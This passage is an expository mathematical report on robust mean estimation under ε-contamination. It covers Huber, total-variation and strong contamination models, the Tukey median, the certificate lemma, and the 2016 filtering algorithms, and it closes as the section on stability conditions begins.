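# Stability conditions for robust estimation under ε-contamination

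## Contaminated samples, and robust estimation before 2016

Robust statistics studies how to make estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong. The errors may come from a faulty instrument, a careless clerk, or deliberate tampering. Statisticians cover all these cases by imagining an adversary who controls a small fraction ε of the sample and can put those points anywhere. This model is called ε-contamination. A method that stays accurate against this adversary also stays accurate under milder corruption.

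Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, trace such adversaries to work by John Tukey in 1960, Peter Huber in 1964 and Frank Hampel in 1971. Classical methods worked well for one variable but badly for many. According to Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the case of many variables became pressing because biological datasets contain natural outliers that can spoil later analysis, and because machine-learning systems face data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data to change what the trained model does. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, models poisoning with the same ε-fraction of arbitrary points, whether the attacker wants to make the model worse in general or to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains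 a particular trigger.

Roughly, a stability condition requires every large subset of the clean data to have nearly the right mean, and nearly the right variance in every direction. If the clean data meet this condition, a fast algorithm can estimate their mean wherever an adversary puts the other points, with an error that does not grow with the number of variables.

### Means, variances and directions

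A sample consists of n points, each with d coordinates, and its mean is the average point. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and v·x is the position of the point x along that direction. The variance in direction v is the average squared distance of the points from their mean, measured along v.

The second-moment matrix M of a sample about a centre c is the average of (x − c)(x − c)ᵀ over the sample points x. For any unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average of (v·(x − c))². When c is the sample mean, M is the covariance matrix and vᵀMv is the variance in direction v, so this one d × d matrix determines the variance in every direction. The top eigenvalue of M is the largest value of vᵀMv over all directions, and the top eigenvector is the direction that attains it. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue, so for a covariance matrix it is the largest variance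 in any direction.

The direction of greatest variance need not be a coordinate axis. For example, the points (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3) have mean (0, 0) and a covariance matrix with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). The variance is 5 along each axis, but 8 along the rising diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, and 2 along the falling diagonal. So v is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the spectral norm is 8. The variances along the two axes are not enough to determine either.

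Moving the single point (−3, −1) to (97, −1) shifts the mean to (25, 0) and raises the average squared horizontal coordinate from 5 to 2,355. Moving it to (9997, −1) instead shifts the mean to (2500, 0). Even in a sample of a million points, one bad point can shift the mean by any amount if it is far enough away.

### What the adversary may see and do

Three versions of the adversary recur in the literature. Write P for the clean distribution, the one whose mean the learner wants.

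In Huber's model, the learner receives independent draws from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. The adversary can choose any distribution Q, but must do so before the sample is drawn. It can only add points, so the clean points are still a random sample from P.

In the total-variation model, the adversary may replace P with any distribution P′ within total-variation distance ε, so the probabilities of any event under P and P′ differ by at most ε. The adversary still chooses P′ before the sample is drawn, but can now remove probability as well as add it. Removal is hard for the learner to detect because a missing upper tail shifts the mean without leaving outliers. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, show that this model contains Huber's, because the mixture's probability of any event A differs from P(A) by ε|P(A) − Q(A)|, which is at most ε.

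In the strong contamination model, the clean set S consists of n points drawn from P. The adversary inspects all of S and replaces up to εn of its points with arbitrary ones. The learner receives only the resulting corrupted set T. The points of T that come from S are the inliers, and the replacements are the outliers. The rest of this report uses this model by default.

It is the hardest of the three, and the reason is partly the inliers. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, point out that the surviving clean points can themselves carry a bias, since the adversary chose which ones to delete. They also prove that an adversary who sees the sample can imitate any adversary who does not. The proof amounts to a coupling. If P and P′ are within ε of each other, one can draw x from P and x′ from P′ jointly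 so that the two coincide with probability at least 1 − ε. The strong adversary looks at each clean x and swaps it for its partner x′ where they differ. The learner ends up with an honest sample from P′ after about εn swaps. (The number of swaps is random, so the proof lets the adversary's budget fluctuate around εn.)

The choice of contamination model matters little for some purposes. Blanc and Valiant prove that any method that works against an adversary who commits in advance also works against the matching adversary who sees the sample, provided the method is run on a random part of a much larger sample. Their bound on the size of this larger sample grows like the fourth power of the original sample size, and some increase is unavoidable. They cite one task, testing the mean of a Gaussian, where n samples suffice against an adversary who adds points blindly, but about n^(4/3) are needed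 against one who adds them after seeing the data.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) gives a tighter comparison for the simpler problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. Up to a constant factor, a learner facing total-variation contamination at level ε needs no more samples than one facing Huber contamination at level 2ε. Letting the adversary see the sample helps it no more than an arbitrarily small percentage increase in ε would. But the paper also shows that the required sample size can jump by a polynomial factor when ε increases by a vanishing fraction of its value, and that a test tuned to a value of ε slightly below the true one can fail completely. This sensitivity is a concern in practice because nobody knows ε exactly.

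Mean estimation seems less sensitive to whether ε is known and to the type of contamination. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, reports that in most cases it makes little difference whether the algorithm knows ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues show how to do without it by running the algorithm for a grid of values of ε and using a tournament to choose among the answers. For the Gaussian mean, *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) reports that the best achievable errors under adversarial and Huber contamination are within a logarithmic factor of each other.

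### Bounded data

If the points cannot go far, the adversary cannot do much. Suppose every point, clean or planted, has length at most R. (A learner who knows R can enforce this by resetting any longer point to zero, which never touches a clean one.) The adversary replaces m ≤ εn clean points xᵢ with planted points yᵢ. The mean then moves by

(1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the replaced points. Each difference has length at most 2R, and there are at most εn of them, so the mean moves by at most 2εR.

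For the second-moment matrix about the origin, fix a direction v. The number vᵀMv changes by

(1/n) · Σ [(v·yᵢ)² − (v·xᵢ)²].

Both squares lie between 0 and R², so each bracket lies between −R² and R², and the total change is at most εR². This holds in every direction, so the matrix changes by at most εR² in spectral norm. An adversary can attain both bounds. Moving points from one end of a diameter to the other shifts the mean by 2εR, and moving points from the origin to distance R changes the matrix by εR².

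Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, use this fact in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. One of their algorithms needs the second-moment matrix of a set of feature vectors, all of length at most 1. Their Lemma F.1 bounds the error of the ordinary average by 2ε plus a sampling term that shrinks as data accumulate. With R = 1, the calculation above gives ε instead of 2ε. One gets 2ε by adding the size of the planted terms to the size of the removed ones, which ignores that the two partly cancel. The factor of two does no harm there, because the looser bound still shows that the ordinary average needs no robust replacement.

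This is not enough because R is usually not a constant. In the standard test case, the clean data are Gaussian with unknown mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. Each of the d coordinates of x − μ has an average square of 1, so the squared length of x − μ averages d, and in high dimension it stays close to d. A typical clean point is therefore about √d from the mean. No radius much smaller than √d covers the clean data, and Diakonikolas and colleagues use a radius of order √(d log n) to cover all n points.

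With R = √d and deviations measured from μ, the bounds allow the mean to move by 2ε√d and the second-moment matrix by εd. When d = 10,000 and 1% of the points are corrupted, the bounds are correct but almost uninformative, because they allow the mean to shift by 2 standard deviations and the second-moment matrix to change by 100, when its true value is 1 in every direction.

An adversary can cause an error this large by planting all the outliers near μ + (1, 1, …, 1), scattered a little so that they do not coincide. Each outlier is at distance about √d from μ, the same as a clean point, and each of its coordinates is about one standard deviation from the mean. Yet together they shift the average by ε√d, a full standard deviation in the example. Diakonikolas and colleagues make the general point that the sample mean can be off by order ε√d even after the learner has removed every obvious outlier.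 The planted points are 100 standard deviations out along the direction (1, …, 1)/√d, but the learner does not know to check that direction.

### One variable, and the error nobody can avoid

With a single variable, the median is a good classical estimator. An adversary who can replace a fraction ε of the points does the most damage by taking points from below the median and putting them above it. This only moves the median from the 50th percentile of the clean data to the percentile 50 + 100ε, and placing the outliers further away does no more damage. A Gaussian is dense near its centre, so percentiles there lie close together. At ε = 0.05, the 55th percentile is 0.126 standard deviations above the mean, and that is the worst the adversary can do in a large sample. In general the error is about 2.5ε standard deviations, plus the usual sampling error of order 1/√n.

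The median is a suitable estimate of the mean only when the two agree on the clean data. For skewed data the standard tool is the trimmed mean, which discards a small fraction of the points at each end and averages the rest. Any outliers that survive trimming must lie within the range of the bulk of the clean data, so the error is about ε times the width of that range. If the clean data have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's (sub-Gaussian data), all but a fraction ε of them lie within about √log(1/ε) standard deviations of the mean, and the error is of order ε√log(1/ε). If the learner knows only that the variance is at most 1, Chebyshev's inequality implies that all but a fraction ε lie within 1/√ε of the mean, and the error is of order √ε.

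Huber's 1964 estimator was a compromise between the mean and the median. It penalises small deviations by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024), Huber proved that it minimises the worst-case variance in the limit of large samples, for normal data with symmetric contamination. Symmetric contamination cannot pull the centre to one side, as all the attacks above aim to do.

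Could a cleverer estimator beat the median? No, and the argument is short enough to give in full. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, write it out for Huber's model. Take two Gaussians with the same covariance and densities φ₁ and φ₂, with centres just far enough apart that their total-variation distance is ε/(1 − ε). If the truth is φ₁, the adversary adds points with density

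((1 − ε)/ε) · max(φ₂ − φ₁, 0),

which fills in the places where φ₂ is higher. If the truth is φ₂, the adversary adds the mirror image, ((1 − ε)/ε) · max(φ₁ − φ₂, 0). The choice of distance between the centres makes each of these a proper probability density. In both cases the learner sees data with density (1 − ε) · max(φ₁, φ₂). It is the same density, so no amount of data and no amount of computing can tell the two cases apart. Whatever the learner answers, it is wrong by at least half the gap between the centres in one of them.

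For variance 1, the gap between the two centres is about 2.5ε. At ε = 0.05 it is 0.132, so every estimator must sometimes err by at least 0.066. The median's worst error in Huber's model, which occurs when all the outliers are far off to one side, is also 0.066. If the adversary can delete points as well as add them, the unavoidable error rises to 0.126, because an equal mixture of two Gaussians at total-variation distance 2ε is within ε of both. The median's worst error is again the same. The argument also holds with many variables, since the two centres differ along a single line, so the unavoidable error for a Gaussian is of order ε in any dimension.

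The floor is higher when the learner can assume less about the clean data, because the adversary can then move a fraction ε of the probability farther out and still produce a distribution that satisfies the assumptions but has a different mean. The table gives these distances and the resulting shifts in the mean for data with variance of order 1, up to constant factors.

| Assumption on the clean data | How far out the adversary can move a fraction ε | Unavoidable error | At ε = 0.01 |
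|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known covariance | stays near the centre | ε | 0.01 |
| Sub-Gaussian tails | √log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Bounded fourth moments | ε^(−1/4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| Bounded covariance | ε^(−1/2) | √ε | 0.1 |

Lai and colleagues give a pair of distributions for the third row. The first puts half its probability on −1 and half on 1. The second moves a fraction ε of that probability to the point ε^(−1/4), so it is the first distribution with a fraction ε of noise. Both have bounded fourth moments, and their means differ by about ε^(3/4).

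Estimating a mean robustly requires some assumption about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of distributions on the line, each of which has exactly one point of positive probability. That point has probability ε and is the mean. Without corruption, the first value to appear twice is the mean. An adversary who can corrupt an ε fraction of the sample can remove every copy of that value, leaving no information about the mean. Under contamination, therefore, the error does not go to zero as the sample grows, and how small it can get depends on the distribution of the clean data.

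### Many variables

The trimmed mean and the median reach these floors for one variable. The trouble starts with the obvious extensions to d variables.

The simplest robust estimator takes the median of each coordinate separately. Each coordinate is then off by order ε, so by Pythagoras the whole vector is off by order ε√d. Lai and colleagues show that the error never exceeds this order. It can reach this order when the planted points lie near μ + (1, …, 1), because they are above the centre in every coordinate and push each median up by about 1.25ε. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 under Huber's model, this attack leaves the coordinate-wise median about 1.27 from the truth, slightly worse than the plain average, which ends up 1.0 away.

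A second extension is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the sample. A computer can find it quickly because the problem is convex. It treats all directions alike, unlike methods that work coordinate by coordinate, but its error can still grow with the dimension. Lai and colleagues analyse a case in which the clean data have variance 0 along the first axis and variance 1 along the others, while all the outliers sit far out on the first axis. At the geometric median, the unit vectors towards the sample points must average to zero. The outliers contribute about ε to this average along the first axis. The clean points are about √d away, almost entirely in the other directions, so if the estimate has moved by t along the first axis, they contribute only about t/√d in the opposite direction. The two contributions balance at t ≈ ε√d, so the error grows with the dimension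 even when the clean points outnumber the outliers a hundred to one.

Other natural estimators do no better. The maximum likelihood estimate of the mean of a Gaussian with known covariance is the sample mean, which a single corrupted point can move arbitrarily far. Kamath notes that discarding every point that is far from most of the others and averaging the rest again gives error of order ε√d.

The breakdown point, an older measure of robustness, doesn't reflect any of this. It is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate off to infinity. The coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of one half, the same as the ordinary median, because the median in each coordinate stays bounded until half the data are bad. Despite this perfect score, the estimate can still be useless in 10,000 dimensions.

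One classical estimator, the Tukey median, does avoid the factor √d. Tukey proposed it in 1975. The depth of a candidate centre θ is the smallest fraction of the data on one side of a hyperplane through θ, taken over all hyperplanes through θ. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. For a single variable, it is the ordinary median.

The deepest point stays close to the true mean by a short argument, which Zhu and colleagues carry out in general. The true mean of a Gaussian has depth 1/2, and corrupting a fraction ε of the data changes the depth of any point by at most ε. The true mean therefore has depth at least 1/2 − ε in the corrupted data. The deepest point has at least that depth too, so its depth in the clean distribution is at least 1/2 − 2ε. For a point at distance t from the Gaussian's centre, some cut through the point leaves only the tail beyond t on one side, and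 the mass of this tail is noticeably smaller than 1/2 unless t is small. At ε = 0.05 the depth must be at least 0.4, which forces t to be at most 0.254 in any dimension.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved the matching statement for finite samples. With n points, the squared error of the Tukey median is of order d/n or ε², whichever is larger, and no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The squared error of the coordinate-wise median can reach order d/n or dε², whichever is larger. They also noted that the coordinate-wise median keeps its clean-data accuracy with up to about √n outliers, and the Tukey median with up to about √(dn). For 10,000 points with 100 coordinates, these limits are roughly 100 and 1,000 outliers.

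Because of the d/n term, even an estimator with "dimension-independent" error needs more data as the number of coordinates grows, with or without an adversary. In the Gaussian case, reducing the sampling error to ε takes about d/ε² points, which is a hundred million for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. "Dimension-independent" means that once the sample is that large, the remaining error depends only on ε. Estimators with error ε√d keep that error no matter how large the sample is.

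The Tukey median has a breakdown point well below one half, and here the choice of adversary matters. For distributions that look symmetric about their centre in every direction, Zhu and colleagues put the breakdown point at 1/3 if the adversary can only add points and at 1/4, in three or more dimensions, if the adversary can also delete them. The example behind the 1/4 starts with equal probability on the four corners of a flat square in three-dimensional space. If the adversary lifts one corner out of the plane, the four points form a tetrahedron. Every point inside it has depth 1/4 and is therefore a Tukey median, so moving the lifted corner towards infinity moves a Tukey median towards infinity too. Without the symmetry, the breakdown point can be as low as 1/(d + 1).

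The Tukey median's main defect is that nobody can compute it at scale. Its definition involves infinitely many cuts. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* credits David Johnson and Franco Preparata (1978) and Thorsten Bernholt (2006) with proving that finding the Tukey median in high dimension is NP-hard, which means no algorithm can do it for every dataset in polynomial time unless P = NP. Diakonikolas and Kane add that the known approximations get worse as the dimension rises. Chen and colleagues extended depth from means to covariance matrices, with the same optimal error, and recommended the resulting estimator in practice for up to about ten variables.

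Brute force is also impractical in high dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method that takes the median along each of a grid of about 2^d directions (the exponent hides a constant), then solves a large linear program to find a point consistent with all the medians. For 50 variables, 2^50 is about a million billion directions. The method's error is of the optimal order ε. With trimmed means instead of medians, it also matches the lower bounds on error for sub-Gaussian data and for data with bounded covariance.

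For decades, statisticians had to choose between a method with error of order ε but running time exponential in d, and a fast method whose error grew with d. A fast method with error ε√d is useful only when ε is well below 1/√d, which for 10,000 variables means that well under 1% of the points are contaminated. Kamath quotes a 1997 retrospective in which Huber asked for methods that could handle a regression with a data matrix of about 2,000 by 50, and remarked that this requirement seemed to exclude all the recent proposals.

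Hardness results covered essentially every known robust estimator, but they did not show that the problem itself was intractable, because they concern computing particular estimators, such as the Tukey median, on arbitrary datasets. The task here is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian, and all but a fraction ε of the data come from that Gaussian, so the data have a great deal of structure that a worst-case dataset lacks. In 2015 nobody knew whether an algorithm could use that structure to run in time polynomial in n and d and still have an error that depends on ε alone.

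## 2016: how a variance check certifies the mean

Two groups independently answered the question in 2016. Diakonikolas and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms that estimate the mean of a Gaussian with known covariance to within order ε√log(1/ε), in any dimension. Lai and colleagues reached order ε√log d when the variance is the same in every direction. For 10,000 variables with 1% of the data corrupted, and ignoring constant factors, these errors are about 0.02 and 0.03, compared with 1 for the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median.

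Both results use the fact that outliers can move the mean a long way only by lying far out in roughly the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction. A computer can check the variance in all directions at once.

### Shifted means and inflated variances

Suppose that a fraction ε of the sample are outliers, and that they move the mean by δ along some direction v. (Ignore for now any bias in the surviving clean points.) The outliers make up only a fraction ε of the average, so to move it by δ they must sit, on average, δ/ε from the true mean μ along v. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so their average squared distance along v is at least (δ/ε)². Their share of the sample is ε, so they add at least

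ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the average squared deviation in that direction.

At ε = 0.01, an adversary who wants to move the mean by half a standard deviation has to place the outliers an average of 50 standard deviations away. This adds 25 to a variance that should be 1. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations requires an average distance of 10 and still doubles the variance.

This check is easy to compute, unlike the Tukey median. The direction of largest variance is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which standard linear algebra algorithms compute in polynomial time.

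The check can certify the mean even though it misses some outliers. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that an adversary can scatter outliers at distance √d from the mean in random directions, where they may be impossible to tell from clean points. These outliers mostly cancel out. With n points in all, they move the mean by only about √(εd/n), which is 0.001 for a hundred million points, 10,000 variables and ε = 0.01. An algorithm only has to deal with what Diakonikolas and Kane call "consequential outliers", the ones that pull the mean in a common direction.

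### The certificate lemma

The argument so far ignored what the adversary can do by deleting clean points. Stability takes care of this. Fix ε < 1/2 and δ ≥ ε. A clean set S is (ε, δ)-stable if, in every subset that keeps at least 1 − ε of its points and for every unit vector v,

- the average of v·(x − μ) is at most δ in absolute value, and
- the average of (v·(x − μ))² is within δ²/ε of 1.

No matter which clean points the adversary deletes, the remaining inliers form one of these subsets. Their mean is therefore within δ of μ, and their variance is close to the true variance in every direction.

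Diakonikolas and Kane state the lemma as follows. Let S be (ε, δ)-stable, and let T be an ε-corrupted version of S with mean μ_T and covariance Σ_T. If the largest eigenvalue of Σ_T is at most 1 + λ, for some λ ≥ 0, then

|μ_T − μ| ≤ O(δ + √(ελ)).

The lemma is called a certificate because the learner can compute λ from T alone, without knowing which points the adversary planted, and a small enough λ guarantees that the ordinary average of the corrupted data is accurate.

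The proof is short, and keeping track of the constants gives the explicit bound 3δ + √(2ελ). Split T into the inliers, a fraction 1 − ε, and the outliers, a fraction ε. (If the adversary replaced fewer points than allowed, move some clean points into the outlier group. The proof assumes nothing about that group.) Write μ_in, μ_out, Σ_in and Σ_out for the means and covariances of the two groups, and D = μ_in − μ_out for the gap between their means. Then

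Σ_T = (1 − ε)Σ_in + εΣ_out + ε(1 − ε)DDᵀ.

This identity splits the spread of T into the spread within each group and the spread between the two means. The overall mean lies between them, at distance ε|D| from μ_in and (1 − ε)|D| from μ_out. The between-group part is therefore [(1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)²]DDᵀ = ε(1 − ε)DDᵀ.

Now let v be the unit vector along D. No direction of T has variance above 1 + λ, so

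1 + λ ≥ (1 − ε) · vᵀΣ_in v + ε · vᵀΣ_out v + ε(1 − ε)|D|².

The middle term is a variance, so it cannot be negative, and dropping it leaves the inequality true.

Stability implies that the inliers' average squared deviation from the true mean μ along v is at least 1 − δ²/ε. Σ_in instead uses deviations from the inliers' own mean μ_in, which lowers this average by the square of v·(μ_in − μ), an amount that is at most δ². The inliers' variance along v is therefore at least 1 − δ²/ε − δ². The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* notes that this correction only changes the constants.

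Putting this in and rearranging gives

ε(1 − ε)|D|² ≤ λ + ε + δ²/ε ≤ λ + 2δ²/ε,

where the last step uses δ ≥ ε. Since 1 − ε is at least 1/2, it follows that

|D| ≤ √(2λ/ε) + 2δ/ε.

Finally, the error of the overall mean has two parts:

μ_T − μ = (μ_in − μ) + ε(μ_out − μ_in).

By stability, the inliers' bias μ_in − μ has length at most δ. The outliers shift the mean by a further ε|D|, which is at most √(2ελ) + 2δ. The total error of the mean is therefore at most 3δ + √(2ελ), which completes the proof.

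Diakonikolas and Kane remark that the proof uses only half of the variance condition, the lower bound on the inliers' variance. Without this bound, deleting a few clean points could cut the variance along v from, say, 1 to 0.5. The adversary could then add outliers that bring the variance back up to 1 and shift the mean by about √(0.5ε), and the variance check would not detect them. Stability limits the drop to δ²/ε, so outliers that make up for it shift the mean by only about √(ε · δ²/ε) = δ. This is why the definition pairs δ for the mean with δ²/ε for the variance.

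If the inliers' variance were too high, the check would fail more often, but the average would be no less accurate when it passed. The upper bound on the inliers' variance becomes necessary when an algorithm acts on a failed check, because the bound ensures that the excess variance comes from outliers.

### An example in 10,000 dimensions

Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, d = 10,000, ε = 0.01, and the sample is large enough to ignore random fluctuations. Deleting 1% of the sample can move its mean by at most 0.027 and lower the average squared deviation in any direction by at most 0.075. Stability with δ = 0.0275 allows both changes, so the lemma's bound is 0.08 + √(0.02λ).

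First let the adversary delete clean points at random and put every outlier 100 standard deviations out along one direction v. As in the earlier attack on the sample mean, this moves the mean by 1. By the identity, the variance along v becomes

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99.99,

which is about a hundred times what it should be.

If the outliers are only 3 standard deviations out along v, with ordinary scatter in the other directions, they shift the mean by just 0.03 and raise the variance along v to 0.99 + 0.0099 × 9 = 1.08. Nobody could identify these outliers individually, because many clean points are also 3 standard deviations out in some direction.

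An adversary can avoid even that small rise in variance. Deleting the 1% of clean points furthest out along v, on both sides, lowers the inliers' variance along v to 0.925. Placing the outliers 2.92 standard deviations out then brings the whole sample's variance back to exactly 1 and shifts the mean by 0.029. No variance check can detect this attack, so the error bound includes a term in δ even when λ = 0.

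| Attack | Largest variance | Actual shift of the mean | Lemma's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outliers 100 out, on one side | 99.99 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| All outliers 3 out, on one side | 1.08 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Outliers 2.92 out, extreme clean points deleted | 1.00 | 0.029 | 0.08 |
| Outliers 100 out, half on each side | 100.99 | 0 | 1.50 |

In the last row, the outliers balance each other, so the mean is exactly right, but the variance is as large as in the worst attack. A large variance therefore does not prove that the mean is wrong, even though a small one certifies the mean. When the variance is large, an algorithm has to remove or down-weight some points and check again.

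Sampling error also affects the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance. For a million clean Gaussian points in 10,000 dimensions, this eigenvalue is about (1 + √(d/n))² = 1.21, so sampling error would hide a rise to 1.08. With a hundred million points, the clean value drops to 1.02, and the rise would be detectable.

### A forerunner from 2009

Looking for outliers along the direction of greatest variance predates 2016. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, used this technique to train a linear classifier, which labels a point by which side of a hyperplane it falls on. In their model, each training example is clean with probability 1 − η, and otherwise an adversary chooses both the point and its label. The clean points are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, so their variance is 1/d in every direction.

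Without noise, a very simple way to learn the hyperplane is to multiply each point by its label, +1 or −1, and average the results. The average is roughly perpendicular to the hyperplane. Noisy examples can shift this average, and they shift it most when they all pull in the same direction. Klivans and colleagues therefore clean the data first. Given m examples, their algorithm finds the direction w with the largest average of (w·x)². If that average is at least 10 log m/d, the algorithm removes every example whose own (w·x)² is at least 10 log m/d, and then looks for a new direction. Each round removes at most 6d log m clean examples and at least 4m log m/d noisy ones, so when m is much larger than d², nearly everything it removes is noise.

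This method can reach a classification error of α at noise rates up to order α²/log(d/α). *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013) lists the earlier rates as about α/d for a general method by Kearns and Li, and α/√d for averaging alone. Compared with these, the new rate falls more slowly as d grows but faster as α shrinks.

The logarithm comes from the stopping rule, which ends the algorithm once the variance in every direction is below 10 log m times its clean value. In the certificate lemma, λ is then of order log m, so the surviving outliers can still shift an average by about √(η log m) standard deviations. Since m has to be a power of d, this shift still depends on the dimension through the logarithm. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares its intuition with the 2009 method, and note that the earlier method has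 this logarithmic loss even against a weaker adversary than theirs.

To remove the loss, an algorithm has to keep going until the variance is within about ε log(1/ε) of 1. A threshold this tight is safe only if the clean data would pass it even after the adversary has deleted a worst-case set of clean points.

### The original "good sets"

Diakonikolas and colleagues ensured this by listing conditions on the clean sample and proving that a large enough Gaussian sample meets them with high probability. The rest of the proof is deterministic. If the clean sample meets the conditions, the algorithm succeeds whatever the adversary does. Their two algorithms use slightly different lists of conditions.

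One algorithm assigns a weight to each point and searches for weights under which no direction has excess variance. Its conditions on the clean points are close to the modern definition of stability. Every clean point must lie within a distance of order √(d log(n/τ)) from μ, where τ is the allowed probability of failure. For every weighting that amounts to discarding at most a small multiple of ε of the data, the weighted mean of the clean points must be within δ₂ of μ, and their weighted second-moment matrix about μ must be within δ₁ of the identity in spectral norm. For Gaussian data, δ₂ is of order ε√log(1/ε) and δ₁ is of order ε log(1/ε), which matches δ₂²/ε, as in stability. A sample of order d/δ₂² points is enough.

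From these conditions they proved an early form of the certificate lemma, in contrapositive form. If a weighted average is a large enough distance Δ from μ, then the weighted second-moment matrix about μ must differ from the identity by at least order Δ²/ε. Because μ is unknown, the algorithm cannot compute this matrix and instead uses deviations from its current estimate. This substitution changes the matrix by only Δ², which is small next to Δ²/ε.

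The other algorithm is the filter, which repeatedly finds the direction of largest variance and discards points far out along it. Diakonikolas and colleagues call a clean set S "good" for the filter if it meets four conditions:

- every point lies within order √(d log(|S|/τ)) of μ;
- in every direction, and for every threshold t, the fraction of points beyond t matches the Gaussian probability to within about ε/t², less a further logarithmic factor;
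- the mean of S is within ε of μ;
- the second-moment matrix of S about μ is within ε of the identity in spectral norm.

Here the mean and variance conditions cover only the full set, not its subsets. The tail condition makes up for this by allowing only a tiny fraction of clean points to lie far out in any direction, so an adversary who deletes a fraction ε of the clean points cannot remove much variance. The proof bounds this loss at order ε log(1/ε). Up to an error of this order, the sample covariance minus the identity therefore equals the outliers' second-moment matrix multiplied by their share of the sample. So a large eigenvalue must come from outliers, and its eigenvector is a direction in which many of them lie far out.

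The filter also uses the tail condition to choose where to cut, by looking for a threshold beyond which there are more points than a Gaussian would produce. But this means the learner must know the data's tails in advance. Up to logarithmic factors, d/ε² clean samples form a good set with high probability, and the filter's error is then of order ε√log(1/ε). The same method works for vectors of independent 0–1 variables, with the same error as long as no variable is almost constant.

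### Halving the dimension

Lai and colleagues started from the same covariance identity but used it differently. They were worried about a version of the false alarm. Suppose the adversary puts a tenth of the outliers at distance √d on either side of the mean along one axis, and the rest at a single point somewhat closer to the mean, in a direction perpendicular to that axis. The balanced pair produces the largest variance, so the top eigenvector lies along the axis. But the mean shifts perpendicular to the axis, so an algorithm that corrected the mean only along the top eigenvector would miss the shift.

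They solve this by considering half of all the directions at once. Once the algorithm has reduced the influence of very distant points, each outlier contributes a squared length of order d at most, so together the outliers add at most order εd to the total variance, summed over d perpendicular directions. The median eigenvalue of the outliers' contribution is at most 2/d times that total, and is therefore at most of order ε.

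The algorithm therefore sorts the eigenvectors of the sample covariance by variance and splits them into a top half and a bottom half. In every direction of the bottom half, the variance is at most 1 + O(ε). By the reasoning behind the certificate lemma, with λ of order ε, the plain average is accurate to order ε there, so the algorithm accepts it. (In this paper's model the adversary only supplies bad points and can't delete clean ones, so deletion adds no bias.) The algorithm then projects the data onto the top half and repeats in d/2 dimensions until one direction is left, where it takes the median.

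The factor √log d comes from combining the errors of all the rounds. Each round halves the dimension, so going from 10,000 dimensions to one takes 14 rounds. Each round contributes an error of order ε in its own set of directions. These sets are perpendicular, so the squared errors add, and the total error is about √14 ≈ 3.7 times the error of one round.

The coordinate-wise median fails as an estimate of the mean, but it is useful here as a rough centre because its error, of order ε√d, is small compared with the clean points' distance of √d from the mean. For Gaussian data the algorithm gives each point x the weight exp(−|x − a|²/s²), where a is the coordinate-wise median and s² is a constant multiple of the total variance, so distant points get almost no weight. Lai and colleagues report that their implementation handled 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions within a couple of seconds on a laptop.

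The method is less accurate when the clean variance differs between directions and the learner does not know by how much. Outliers can then add as much variance as the gap between the largest and smallest clean variances without being detected, so λ is effectively a constant. The error rises to order √ε · √log d (for a largest variance of 1).

Lai and colleagues' error bound includes the factor √log d, but it applies to far more than Gaussian data. They assume only that, in every direction, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean is at most a constant C₄ times the square of the variance. For data with variance 1 in every direction, the error is of order ε^(3/4)√log d, within a factor √log d of the unavoidable error for this class.

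They proved that discarding a fraction ε of such a distribution's probability moves the mean by at most (8C₄ε³)^(1/4) standard deviations in any direction, and lowers the variance by at most a fraction of order √(C₄ε). If δ is of order ε^(3/4), then δ²/ε is of order √ε, so these bounds have the same form as the two stability conditions, but they don't require the data to be Gaussian.

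## 2017 to 2019: stability and resilience as conditions on the clean data

Each of the 2016 algorithms had its own list of conditions on the clean sample, and most of the proofs relied on particular distributions. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) looked for one simple condition, which they called resilience, under which a learner can recover the mean, regardless of running time. Resilience restricts only the means of large subsets, while stability, the condition used in the certificate lemma, also restricts their variances. The 2019 survey by Diakonikolas and Kane gives the standard form of stability.

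Stability and resilience are properties of a finite set of points, so probability matters only for the separate question of which kinds of random samples have them.

### The parts of the stability condition

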